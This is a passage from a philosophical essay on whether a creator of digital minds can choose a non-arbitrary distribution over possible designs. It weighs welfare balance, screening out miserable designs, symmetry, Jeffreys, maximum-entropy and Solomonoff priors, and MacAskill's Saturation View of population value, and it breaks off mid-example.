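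If some of the drawn minds can feel pleasure and pain, and we have no reason to expect more of one than the other, we might assume that they balance. Carl Shulman argued for a similar balance in a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He imagined computer hardware optimised to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware optimised to do the same for pain. He expected the two to be equally efficient by symmetry, since both feelings would make similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection.

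His argument is about hardware that somebody has built for a purpose, so it doesn't tell us what a typical random design would feel. For that, we would need a way to pair the designs. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of drawing design *x*, and *w*(*x*) the welfare of the resulting mind, which is positive for a good life and negative for a bad one. Suppose that each design *x* has exactly one partner *x*′, and that partners always have the same probability and opposite welfare. Then

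average welfare = Σ *p*(*x*)*w*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*′)*w*(*x*′) = −Σ *p*(*x*)*w*(*x*) = −average welfare.

Only zero is equal to its own negative, so the average is zero. Both conditions are hard to meet.

A mind and its partner with reversed feelings have the same probability only if their designs are equally long. If a reversal takes ten extra bits in either direction, happy minds could still outnumber miserable ones by about a thousand to one, or the other way round. A different programming language could change the number of extra bits.

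Opposite welfare is even harder to guarantee, because minds act on what they feel. If one mind loves heat and another hates it just as much, and both are locked in a hot room for an hour, one enjoys the hour as much as the other suffers. But if they are free to leave, the second mind does so within a minute, and the pair has far more pleasure than pain. Minds that can change their situation therefore make a positive balance more likely. But a mind that can't rearrange its world, and would be content with only one of a million possible arrangements, will probably be discontented.

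In a comment on Shulman's post, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we shouldn't expect as many pleasant mental states as unpleasant ones. Shulman replied that evolution had reason to link pain to damage, but artificial minds needn't have that link. This is a good answer for a designer who can choose what causes pain. A creator who draws minds at random doesn't make that choice, so she can't rule out that painful states are more common than pleasant ones, though Gwern's point about deadly states doesn't show that they are.

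Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning. He asks whether a joule could produce more fear or more pride, which we can't answer without a unit for each, and he thinks pleasure and pain have the same problem. He also points out that pleasure and pain could be produced equally efficiently but at different intensities. One machine could produce ten hours of mild pleasure from the energy that another uses for an hour of agony ten times as strong. There may also be no pleasure that matches the worst pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone.

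Behaviour might not reveal whether a mind's life is good or bad. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* asks why animals have both pleasant and unpleasant feelings instead of different degrees of one. Two minds could both always choose whatever feels best, even if one's feelings range from mild to intense pleasure and the other's from agony to mild discomfort. If their feelings rank the options in the same order, they will make the same choices. A creator who counts minds by behaviour would treat them as a single mind, with no definite answer to whether its life is worth living.

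### Why animals are a poor guide

Animals are the only minds whose welfare anyone has been able to study. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave an intuitive and a mathematical argument that most of them probably suffer more than they enjoy. The intuitive argument is that most animals have far more offspring than can survive, so a typical life is short and ends badly.

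*Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) identifies an error in the mathematical argument. In the model, animals enjoy reproducing successfully and suffer when they fail. Both feelings use up resources, and natural selection makes the contrast between them as large as those resources allow. If nine animals fail for each one that succeeds, suffering uses resources nine times as often as enjoyment, so evolution should make each failure less painful. Total suffering can therefore be greater or less than total enjoyment.

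To illustrate this, Groff and Ng assume that the strength of a feeling grows with the logarithm of what an animal spends on it. With nine failures for each success, their formulas give these results for two budgets, where the larger is three times the smaller:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering of each animal that fails | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Total suffering of the nine | 0.95 | 7.19 |
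| Enjoyment of the one that succeeds | 2.30 | 3.00 |

There is more enjoyment than suffering with the smaller budget, but more suffering than enjoyment with the larger one. Groff and Ng therefore suggest that suffering may outweigh enjoyment in species with more intense experiences.

Groff himself cautions in *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019) that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment outweighs suffering. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, rejects the argument that evolution would soften suffering that an animal can hardly avoid. He thinks we learn more from studying the lives of representative animals than from economic models.

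Even a correct model of animals wouldn't apply to programs drawn uniformly, because natural selection didn't shape them. It would be more relevant to a lottery over variations on human minds, such as Egan's, because those minds would inherit much of what evolution gave us. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments in a fire, but no single meal or act of mating improves those chances as much per second.

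### How a few extreme minds can dominate

Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds could have far better lives than any human. They call a mind a super-beneficiary if it gets much more well-being than a human could from the same resources. There are several ways this might happen:

- A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- A mind without boredom or tolerance could go on enjoying the same intense pleasure.
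- A mind could have wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.
- If welfare increases faster than the cost of building a mind, a few giant minds could have more of it than a large population of small ones.

Most of these have a miserable version. A mind that wanted there to be *fewer* than fourteen stars would never get its wish, and a fast mind in pain would suffer for thousands of years. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss super-patients, whose interests would count for more than a human's because of their higher moral status. Some philosophers deny that any being could have a higher status than humans, but Shelly Kagan thinks one could, because the capacities that give humans their status could exist to a greater degree.

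Such minds could determine the average welfare of a draw even if they were extremely rare. Suppose that 999,999 of every million designs have a life worth 1 unit, and the remaining one has a life worth −10,000,000. The average is

(999,999 − 10,000,000) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ −9.

If the creator tested the lottery with a thousand draws, there would be a 99.9% chance that every mind had a good life, and she might well conclude that it was safe to continue. If the extreme mind's life were worth +10,000,000 instead, the average would be about +11, but her test would almost certainly give the same results.

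The average can also depend on the largest mind she allows. Suppose half of the minds have lives worth 2 units, a quarter have lives worth 4, an eighth 8, and so on, with larger minds in the rarer groups. Each group adds one unit to the average, so the average keeps rising as she admits larger minds. If the lives in the rarest groups were bad instead of good, the average would keep falling.

One extreme mind could also affect everyone else. If it benefited much more than others from energy or computing time, it might have a stronger claim to those resources than a whole population of ordinary minds. People who accepted a simple form of utilitarianism would have to give it everything except what they needed to keep supplying it.

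### The case against drawing blind

A creator who draws minds at random can foresee that there will be victims without knowing who they will be. If one design in a million leads to a miserable life and she draws ten million minds, the chance that none is miserable is about 1 in 22,000. These victims would exist and could complain, whatever we think about merely possible minds.

She might reply that the happy minds would make up for the miserable ones. Many people reject this because they accept the procreative asymmetry, the view that we have strong reason not to create someone who would be miserable but no comparable reason to create someone just because they would be happy. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan for the second half, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people."

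Suppose that 99 of every 100 drawn minds have lives worth +10, and one has a life worth −10. If happiness and misery count equally, each hundred draws add 980 units of value. If happy lives count for nothing, the same draws do 10 units of harm and no good, so the creator should not make them. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a less strict version, on which happy lives can offset miserable ones but don't otherwise give us a reason to create them. The lottery would then be permissible, but its happy minds would give the creator no reason to hold it.

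The strict version gives even ordinary parents a reason not to have children, because it counts every child's small risk of a miserable life but not the child's likely happiness. Parents can reply that they know a lot about what a child needs, and that children also matter to people who already exist. The creator has a much weaker defense because she doesn't know what the next mind will need. As Bostrom and Shulman note, what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human.

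Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose several duties for people who create digital minds. Creators should consider the welfare of any mind with moral status. If a mind will be able to judge its own creation, they should design it so that it is likely to approve. They should also try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, since someone could engineer a mind to consent to misery. A creator who runs randomly drawn minds without examining their designs can't fulfil these duties.

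### Screening out the miserable designs

The natural remedy is to inspect each design and reject it if the resulting mind would have a bad life. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have adequately good lives, whether because of their treatment or their design.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 designs would lead to miserable lives and 100 to happy ones. Without screening, each design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn. Perfect screening would remove the 900 miserable designs and raise each happy design's chance to 1 in 100. The lottery would still be uniform over the designs that pass, but no longer over all possible minds.

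Perfect screening is also unlikely. If the test gets 99% of each group right, it passes 99 of the 100 happy designs and 9 of the 900 miserable ones, so one in twelve minds drawn from the designs that pass is miserable. The creator can't test a design by running it, because that would create the minds she wants to avoid. She has to predict welfare from the design, which requires a theory of consciousness. If she wrongly believes that only living tissue can feel, she will pass every miserable program as harmless.

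The creator also needs to know where a life stops being worth living. The Global Priorities Institute notes that people often claim, mainly from intuition, that most farmed or wild animals have lives below this level. It asks whether anyone could establish this for broiler chickens or Atlantic cod. If the creator can't judge whether a cod's life is worth living, she will have more trouble judging the life of a mind unlike any on Earth.

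The main theories of well-being may largely agree about familiar lives, but they disagree sharply about strange ones. If a mind happily counted blades of grass forever, someone who thinks only pleasure matters would say its life was good, but someone who thinks a good life requires knowledge, friendship and achievement might disagree. A uniform draw would presumably contain many minds at least as strange, so the choice of theory could determine most judgments about whether the drawn minds' lives are good.

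Screening lives against a minimum ranks them into two groups, so the creator still has to judge lives, which the lottery was supposed to spare her. A defender of the lottery can say that screening is much less demanding than a full ranking, because she compares each life only with the minimum, and that every design above the minimum still gets an equal chance. But if she raises the minimum to allow for mistakes, she also has to judge how far above the original minimum each life would be.

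It is also hard to explain why she should use her judgements only to apply the minimum. If she can tell that one mind would have a life worth 1 unit and another a life worth 100, she ignores that knowledge by giving both an equal chance. The procreative asymmetry could explain this, since it gives her no reason to create either mind for its own sake. But on Parfit's principle, if she is going to create exactly one of the two, she should choose the one with the better life.

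## Can any rule pick out a distribution that is not arbitrary?

A creator who draws minds uniformly has to decide what to be uniform over, and her decision can change the population completely. She could avoid the decision if some rule determined the right distribution from facts about minds. For similar problems, statisticians, mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several rules that derive a distribution from something more basic, such as symmetries, observations, distances or the lengths of programs.

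### Symmetry

Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's chord problem had a definite answer. In a 1973 paper, he imagined someone tossing straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. Bertrand's problem doesn't specify the circle's position or size, or the direction it is viewed from, so Jaynes inferred that the answer shouldn't change if we shift, enlarge or turn the circle. His method, which he called the principle of transformation groups, is to find the transformations that leave the problem the same and then choose probabilities that those transformations also leave the same.

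The most important requirement is that shifts make no difference. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and contains a small disc with a radius of 1/10. A random chord should be equally likely to cross the disc wherever the disc lies. If the distances of chords from the centre are uniform, a chord has a 10% chance of crossing the disc in any position. If the midpoints of chords are uniform by area, the chance is only 1% for a disc at the centre, but about 10% for a disc centred 0.8 of the way to the edge. The midpoint method therefore fails the requirement, as does the method that picks two endpoints. Jaynes concluded that the distance method is right and that the chance of a long chord is 1/2. He and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the 128 straws that landed across it closely matched his prediction.

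Drory objects that the same symmetries can support every one of Bertrand's answers, because the effect of a shift depends on how one selects the chord. Symmetry therefore gives an answer only after someone has chosen a selection method. Suppose that pebbles fall evenly on the floor instead of straws, and that each pebble inside the circle marks the midpoint of a chord. Shifting the circle still makes no difference, but the chance of a long chord is now 1/4.

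Once that is settled, symmetry can resolve some real disagreements. The creator in the earlier example let a mind take between 1 and 10 milliseconds for each step of thought. The chance of a mind that takes more than 500 steps per second was 11% if she drew the time uniformly and 56% if she drew the speed uniformly. If she decides that multiplying every mind's speed by the same factor should make no difference, the density must be proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time per step. This density gives equal probability to ranges with equal ratios, such as 1 to 2 milliseconds and 2 to 4 milliseconds. The chance of a mind that fast is then log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 30%, whether she works with times or speeds. But she still has to supply the limits of 1 and 10 milliseconds, because without them the total probability would be infinite.

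The general tool for deriving a distribution from symmetry is Haar measure, which Alfréd Haar introduced in 1933. For a suitable group of transformations, it is the only measure of size, apart from the choice of unit, that all of them leave unchanged. For rotations of a circle, it is arc length. A rotation can carry any point on the circle to any other, so the symmetry determines the whole distribution.

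To use this rule for minds, the creator has to decide which transformations leave a mind the same kind of thing. For the earlier agent that either acts or refrains in each of ten situations, she might say that reordering the situations makes no difference, and neither does swapping acting and refraining in all of them at once. These transformations can't turn an agent that acts in five situations into one that acts in all ten. They sort the 1,024 possible agents into six groups but don't determine how much probability each group should get, so the lottery over tables and the lottery over activity levels both satisfy the rule.

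If the allowed transformations also include reversing a single choice, any agent can be turned into any other, and only the uniform lottery over tables satisfies the symmetry. But reversing a single choice could turn an agent that always helps people into one that watches a child drown. Calling these two agents interchangeable already assumes that they should have equal chances, which is what the symmetry was supposed to establish.

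The same is true of Nora and Omar. A mirror image of Nora, with left and right swapped throughout, is plausibly the same kind of thing as Nora, so it should have the same chance of being chosen. This doesn't help us compare Nora with Omar. A transformation that exchanged the two would help, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept it as a symmetry without already thinking they should be equally likely.

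### Distinguishability

In 1946, the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same distribution however we label the parameters. It spreads probability according to how easily an observer could tell neighbouring values apart. Let *f*(*x* | θ) be the probability of observing *x* when the parameter has the value θ. The rule is

density at θ ∝ √*I*(θ), where *I*(θ) = the average of (d log *f*(*x* | θ) / dθ)².

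*I*(θ) is called the Fisher information. It is large when a small change in θ makes a big difference to what the observer is likely to see.

Suppose a mind takes its steps of thought at random moments, at an average rate of *v* per second, and an observer counts its steps for one second. The count typically varies by about the square root of its average. At a rate of 100, it varies by about 10, so rates of 100 and 110 differ by about one typical fluctuation. At a rate of 900, it varies by about 30, so rates of 900 and 910 are three times as hard to tell apart. Jeffreys's rule therefore gives the range from 100 to 110 about three times the probability of the range from 900 to 910.

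If rates can range from 100 to 1,000 steps per second, the chance of a mind that takes more than 500 is about 43%. We get the same figure if we describe minds by the average time between steps, because the density changes to compensate exactly for the new description. This is an advantage over uniform sampling, which gave different answers for time and speed.

But the answer depends on how the observer measures speed. Suppose the observer times how long the mind takes to complete 1,000 steps, instead of counting steps for a fixed time. The measurement now has the same percentage error at every speed, so the density is proportional to 1/*v*, and the chance falls to 30%, even though the minds are the same. A statistician may be able to accept this, because she knows which experiment she will do. The creator has no particular experiment in mind, so she would have to choose one just to get a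 distribution.

The rule also fails for any feature of a mind that no observation can reveal. Suppose one parameter of a design controls how pleasant the mind's life feels and has no effect on what the observer sees. The Fisher information for that parameter is zero everywhere, so the rule provides no distribution for it. The creator could include brain scans, or even the mind's own experiences, in the observations. But she would need to know how likely each experience is for each design, and that requires a theory of consciousness.

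### Similarity

Leinster and Roff (2019), in *The maximum entropy of a metric space*, derive a distribution from distances alone. They convert the distance *d* between two points into a similarity, e^(−*d*), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for very distant ones. A distribution is diverse if the things drawn from it tend to be dissimilar. One way to measure this is

diversity = 1 ÷ (the average similarity of two independent draws).

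Infinitely many related measures take the average in different ways, and they can rank two distributions differently by diversity. Leinster and Roff prove that some distribution nevertheless maximises all of them at once. Their theorem requires the space to be compact, which rules out, for example, an infinite list of minds that are all at least a distance of 1 from one another, so the creator would still need something like a cut-off.

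Suppose the only possible minds are Nora, a near-copy of Nora with a different favourite number, and Omar. The two Noras are a distance of 0.01 apart, and each is a distance of 10 from Omar. The Noras have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and almost none to Omar. If each mind has a one-third chance of being chosen, the diversity is about 1.8. If each Nora has a one-quarter chance and Omar has a one-half chance, the diversity rises to about 2.0, which is almost exactly its maximum.

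This result is attractive because the rule treats the two nearly identical Noras almost as one mind, so adding a third near-copy would hardly reduce Omar's chance. A uniform lottery over program files lacks this protection, since anyone can multiply Nora's entries by adding comments to her file.

However, the result depends on the unit of distance. If we multiply all the distances by 100, the similarity of the two Noras falls to 0.37, and the most diverse distribution gives each of them 29.7% and Omar 40.6%. If we multiply the distances by 1,000, all three minds have almost the same chance.

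Leinster and Roff point out that the scale is somewhat arbitrary in many uses of metric spaces. They remove the scale by letting the distances grow without limit, and call the resulting distribution the uniform measure. On any finite set, this measure gives every point the same chance, so Nora's near-copy gets a full share again. To prevent that, the creator has to choose a scale, which amounts to deciding how different two minds must be to count as two.

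The uniform measure is more informative for infinite spaces. For a solid region of ordinary space, it agrees with volume. It can also have surprising results:

- If we join a filled square to a line segment, the segment gets no probability at all. A family of minds with only one adjustable parameter could lose out completely to a family with two.
- For the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, together with 0, the measure puts all the probability on 0. If infinitely many minds came ever closer to one limiting mind in this way, the creator would always draw the limiting mind.

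The larger problem is how to define the distances between minds. Doubrovinski's metric leaves the distance between Nora and Omar undefined, because they behave differently. The creator could compare minds by the share of situations in which they respond differently, but that share depends on how she divides up the situations. She could ask people to judge how similar minds are, but people might see fine differences between humans and think all octopus-like minds are much the same.

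Even for a single parameter, different ways of measuring the distance between minds give different distributions. In the speed-of-thought example, Jeffreys's rule is the special case in which the distance between two minds is how easily an observer could tell them apart.

| Rule | What the creator has to supply | Chance of more than 500 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | multiplying all speeds by the same factor makes no difference | 30% |
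| Jeffreys's rule | the observer counts steps for a fixed time | 43% |
| Jeffreys's rule | the observer times a fixed number of steps | 30% |
| Uniform measure | distance is the difference in time per step | 11% |
| Uniform measure | distance is the difference in speed | 56% |
| Uniform measure | distance is the difference in the logarithm of speed | 30% |

30% appears three times because each time the creator's choice gives equal ratios of speed equal weight. That is a good reason to use 30% if she thinks ratios are what matter, but someone who cares about differences in thoughts per second could reasonably prefer 56%.

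### Simplicity

The universal distribution, which grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff and others in the 1960s, needs neither distances nor a cut-off. The creator tosses a fair coin over and over and feeds the results to a universal computer, which can run any program. The computer reads as many tosses as it needs, runs them as a program, and outputs a string. That string can be a mind design. As Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, defines it, the probability that a computer *U* outputs the string *s* is

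P_U(*s*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *x*) over all programs *x* that make *U* output *s*.

A toy computer has only four programs. The programs 0 and 110 both output Nora's design, 10 outputs Omar's, and 111 outputs the design of a third mind, Mira. Nora has a chance of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, Omar has a chance of 1/4, and Mira has a chance of 1/8. All eight results of three tosses are equally likely, but five of them lead to Nora, so the lottery is uniform over coin tosses but far from uniform over minds.

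Similarly, if a computer ignores everything after a program's end, a uniform draw from files of a fixed length treats every file equally but strongly favours short programs. Whether it treats minds equally depends on whether minds are files or programs.

Any ordinary distribution over an infinite list gives almost all its probability to some finite part of the list. This is one argument that we have to favour short designs, but it supports only a very weak preference for simplicity. It is compatible with a distribution in which the chances rise with length for the first trillion bits, and it doesn't explain why each extra bit should halve a program's chance.

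The universal distribution also depends on which universal computer the creator uses. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which limits how much this can matter. Suppose that some string of *c* bits makes computer *U* behave like computer *V* from then on. The coin tosses begin with that string with probability 2^(−*c*), and *U* then outputs each design exactly as often as *V* would. Therefore

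P_U(*s*) ≥ 2^(−*c*) × P_V(*s*) for every design *s*.

Mathematicians who study very long strings can often ignore the number *c* because it is the same for every design, but the creator has to take it into account. Even a *c* of 100 bits allows a design's chance to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Müller shows how much the choice of computer can matter, using a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. If that string is Omar's design, its probability on an ordinary computer is about 2^(−1,000,000). Another computer could output Omar's design if the first toss is 0, and otherwise treat the remaining tosses as the ordinary computer would. This computer can also run any program, so it is also universal, but Omar's probability on it is more than one half.

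Most people would say that the second computer is rigged, and Müller tried to make this judgement precise. The rigged computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. He imagined a random walk in which each computer reads random bits and turns into whichever computer those bits make it imitate. The walk would seldom reach a rigged computer. If the share of time it spent at each computer settled to a fixed value in the long run, those shares could serve as weights. Averaging over all computers with these weights would give a universal distribution that didn't depend on any one of them.

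But he proved that there are no such shares. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the first passes to the second with probability 1/2, the second passes to the third with probability 3/4, the third passes to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. Once the walk is at the start of this chain, the chance that it follows the chain forever is at least

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

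The walk can therefore drift away and never come back. The method works for some restricted sets of computers, but the creator would have to choose a set. If we rename the outputs of every computer in a working set in the same way, we get another working set, and many renamings change the probabilities. For minds, a renaming could be a change of file format, such as listing Nora's memories before her temperament instead of after it. Müller thinks that every other attempt to avoid choosing a computer will fail for the same reason. He proves this only for his own method, but anyone proposing a new method would have to explain why one file format is better than another.

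Legg and Hutter, whose measure of intelligence uses a similar distribution over environments, admit that changing the computer can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They suggest allowing only simple computers, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols. This would exclude the computer that favours Omar, because his design would have to be built into it. The restriction is sensible, but we would still have to decide to measure simplicity by states and symbols, and many different computers would remain within the limit.

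People who use the universal distribution for prediction have another reply. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that it is hard to agree on a formal definition of a "natural" computer, but holds that the choice of computer matters only when there is little data, because the predictions stop depending on it as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this reply conflicts with another one that defenders need. No computer program can calculate the universal distribution exactly, so defenders say that we can use computable approximations. But different approximations don't always converge, however much data they get. Defenders must therefore either give up the claim that predictions will eventually agree or accept a method that nobody can use.

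The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that a universal method of prediction can't be computable, in an argument that Sterkenburg (2026) presents in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any computable method of predicting the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by adding, at each step, a bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach does not avoid this conflict between universality and computability.

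Eventual agreement helps someone making predictions, but it doesn't help the creator, because no data will arrive to correct her choice of computer before the minds exist. She doesn't need to calculate the universal distribution to draw from it, though. She only has to toss the coin and run the computer. Because some programs never finish, she also needs a time limit, and the distribution she samples from depends on the limit she chooses.

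She might also dislike the minds she drew, because the universal distribution favours short designs, whereas a uniform draw over strings favours the longest allowed. If one mind has a program of 1,000 bits and another needs at least 1,100, the first will be about 10³⁰ times as common, unless the second has a great many programs. If something as simple as Yampolskiy's machine with 22 instructions counts as a mind, she could expect to draw it and machines much like it repeatedly. Someone who especially values simple minds might accept that, but it doesn't give every mind an equal chance.

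### Our own minds as evidence

Perhaps we could learn the right weights from the fact that we are human. According to Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. Suppose 95% of people have one version of a gene and 5% have another. Someone who knows which version she has, but not which is more common, should bet that hers is the common one. By similar reasoning, we should expect our minds to be fairly typical.

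Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, notes that humans don't seem typical, because other animals vastly outnumber us and many of them are probably conscious. He suggests weighting each moment of experience in proportion to the size of the mind that has it. He compares this to the surface of the Earth, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

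Suppose there are a million conscious insects for each human, and no other minds. If every mind counts equally, the chance of being human is about one in a million. If minds count by size, and a human mind is a million times as large as an insect's, the chance is one half. Being human therefore looks like strong evidence for weighting minds by size, and a creator might take this as a hint about how to weight possible minds.

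This argument depends on its reference class. If we include only beings who can wonder whether they are typical, humans are typical without any weighting. The argument also needs a way to measure the size of a mind. Pereira suggests the measure from integrated information theory, but under that theory the same program can have very different amounts of consciousness on different machines. He accepts that we don't know whether human minds are large enough to make up for their small numbers.

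Weighting by size would make humans untypical again if there were enough minds much larger than ours. Pereira uses this to argue that superintelligent AI probably won't come to dominate the future. The creator can't draw a similar conclusion about possible minds, since the space of designs includes enormous minds whether or not anyone builds them. And even if someone unsure which mind they are should expect to be a large one rather than a small one, it wouldn't follow that large minds should have a better chance of being created.

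### Choosing the rule

Derek Parfit discussed a similar difficulty in his 1998 essay *Why Anything? Why This?*, which asks why reality is the way it is, out of all the ways it could have been. If every possible world exists, the reason might be that this is the fullest way for reality to be. If reality is instead as good as it could be, the reason might be that this way is best. Parfit called a feature that explains reality in this manner a Selector.

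We can ask why reality has that Selector rather than another. A higher Selector might explain this, but no Selector can explain why it is itself in force, because it must already be in force to explain anything. Parfit concluded that at the highest level it must simply be a fact that one Selector applies, or that none does. He didn't think this made Selectors worthless, because a feature can explain why reality is as it is even if nothing explains why that feature matters.

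The creator's rules are like Selectors. She could choose the distribution that is most symmetrical, is most diverse or most favors simple designs, and then look for a higher rule to choose between these rules. If the higher rule is to prefer whichever rule needs the fewest inputs, she would still have to decide how to count inputs and why fewer is better. She can't reach a distribution by adding rules until no choices remain.

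Nobody chose Parfit's highest Selector, if there is one, so there may be no reason for it. But the creator is making a choice, and she can have reasons for it even when no theorem determines it. Suppose she wants to create many different kinds of mind, won't create any whose life is likely to be miserable, and counts two minds as different only if their experiences differ noticeably. Given these values, she would exclude some designs and then use something like Leinster and Roff's most diverse distribution at a particular scale. If someone asks why Nora's near-copy has hardly any effect on Omar's chance, she can answer that creating the near-copy as well as Nora would add very little variety.

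Someone with different values would choose differently, so in one sense her distribution is still arbitrary. But that is true of almost any decision that depends on values, and we don't usually call a decision arbitrary just because someone else could reasonably have decided differently. We object when someone has no reason for a choice that matters, or hides the real reason. A creator who drew uniformly from files in the language C and claimed that this was neutral between all possible minds would face that objection. Her choice of language would affect which minds came to exist, and she would have given no reason for it.

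Stating one's values openly doesn't make them good. A creator who announced that she enjoyed watching minds suffer, and weighted her lottery accordingly, would be doing something terrible, though not arbitrary. The minds she created could also complain that they had no say in the values that produced them. Openness still helps, because other people can see what they disagree with and try to change her mind before the draw.

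Her reasons will also leave some details open. A town may have good reasons for a speed limit of about 30 miles per hour near a school, but no reason to prefer 30 to 31. Similarly, the creator may have good reasons to treat the two Noras as nearly one mind, but none for setting their distance at 0.01 instead of 0.02. That choice is harmless here because Omar's chance is about one half either way. But if a small change in the scale would replace most of the population or make many more minds miserable, she would need a reason for her exact number.

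## Is covering the space better than drawing from it at random?

A creator who wants many kinds of mind can divide the space of possible minds into regions and deliberately put a mind in each, instead of sampling at random. A population's coverage is the share of the space it represents, and deliberate placement usually achieves more coverage with fewer minds than random sampling does. But the creator needs a reason to want coverage and a way to measure it.

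The idea that a good world contains many kinds of things is very old. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a generous maker wants the world to contain every kind of living thing. Leibniz wrote in the *Theodicy* (1710) that nobody would think it wise to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. The historian Arthur Lovejoy named the idea the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). Its strongest form says that every kind of thing that could exist does exist, which would include minds in constant agony. A milder form says that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life instead of only the best kind.

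The philosopher William MacAskill cites the milder form in *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft from the research organisation Forethought. The theory in the draft, which he developed with Christian Tarsney, ranks populations partly by how widely their welfare is spread over the space of possible experiences.

### The monoculture problem

MacAskill asks us to compare two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives, and hardly any two are alike. In Homogeneity, the same number of individuals exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply the opposite:

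- **Pareto.** If the same individuals exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first while none are worse off, the first world is better.
- **Anonymity.** If two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Nora's life is worth 10, Omar's 9 and Mira's 8. By Pareto, raising Omar's and Mira's lives to 10 is an improvement. By Anonymity, the improved world is exactly as good as a world with three Noras, because both contain three lives worth 10. The world with three Noras is therefore better than the original world with Nora, Omar and Mira.

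To avoid this result, MacAskill restricts both principles to comparisons between worlds with the same kinds of life. If Omar and Mira become happier without becoming more like Nora, the world still improves. But three different lives worth 10 each are no longer interchangeable with three copies of one life.

The choice could become practical if people can build digital minds. They could search for the design that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources, then copy it as often as physics allows. Nearly every existing theory of population ethics implies that they should do this, which MacAskill calls the monoculture problem. Parfit's principle about equally large populations also supports copying, since the copies would have a higher quality of life than a varied population would.

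MacAskill thinks variety is good in itself, as well as useful for helping a society learn and for hedging against mistakes about what is valuable. He thinks most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time, would prefer a wide range of wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if they would never get bored. He also observes that Michelangelo's *David* seems to have more value than its thousandth replica.

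In the forum discussion of *The Saturation View*, Paolo Lammens replies that nobody can really imagine repetition without boredom. He says we picture ourselves getting tired of the best experience, even though the example rules this out, and then count that loss again as a loss of variety. This is a reasonable doubt about the thought experiment, but someone could accept it and still feel that a universe of identical lives lacks something worth having.

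One of MacAskill's readers suggests that copying one person might not maximise welfare. If friendship makes a life better, and friendship with your own copy is worth less than friendship with someone else, a world of Noras would be worse for each Nora. The creator would then do better to copy a whole community. The reader finds endless copies of an improved Earth much less objectionable than endless copies of one person, so part of the intuition against monoculture may be about how little variety there is within whatever is copied.

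### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, adding a mind to a crowded region of the space does less good than adding one to an empty region. Each mind has a type, which is its qualitative kind, and a level of welfare, which isn't part of its type. The space of types has a metric and a measure.

MacAskill compares this space to a colour wheel in the dark, with a tiny lamp above each point. Creating a mind with positive welfare adds current to the lamp above its type and, more weakly, to the lamps nearby. The total current at a point *s* is called its intensity. In the simplest version, it is

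I⁺(*s*) = the sum, over all minds with positive welfare, of *u* × κ(*d*(*t*, *s*) ÷ *R*(*u*)).

Here *t* is a mind's type, *u* is its welfare, and *d*(*t*, *s*) is the distance from *t* to *s*. κ falls from 1 at the mind's own type to 0 at a distance of *R*(*u*), the limit of the mind's reach, which can be greater for happier minds.

A saturation function φ then converts intensity into brightness. It rises from 0 towards 1, but each extra unit of intensity adds less brightness than the one before. The "cap density" *C*(*s*) determines how much value is available at each point when it is fully lit. Minds with negative welfare have a separate set of lamps, with intensity I⁻. The value of a world is

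V = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(I⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(I⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*),

where μ is the measure. In other words, we add up the brightness from good lives over the whole wheel and subtract the brightness from bad ones. Since the caps have a finite total, there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be.

The Forethought draft illustrates this with a grid of nine coloured cells, each representing a type of mind. Lives with almost no welfare, good or bad, belong to the middle cell and affect only that cell. The welfare of any other mind is divided equally among its own cell and all the neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones. The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), and every cell has the same cap.

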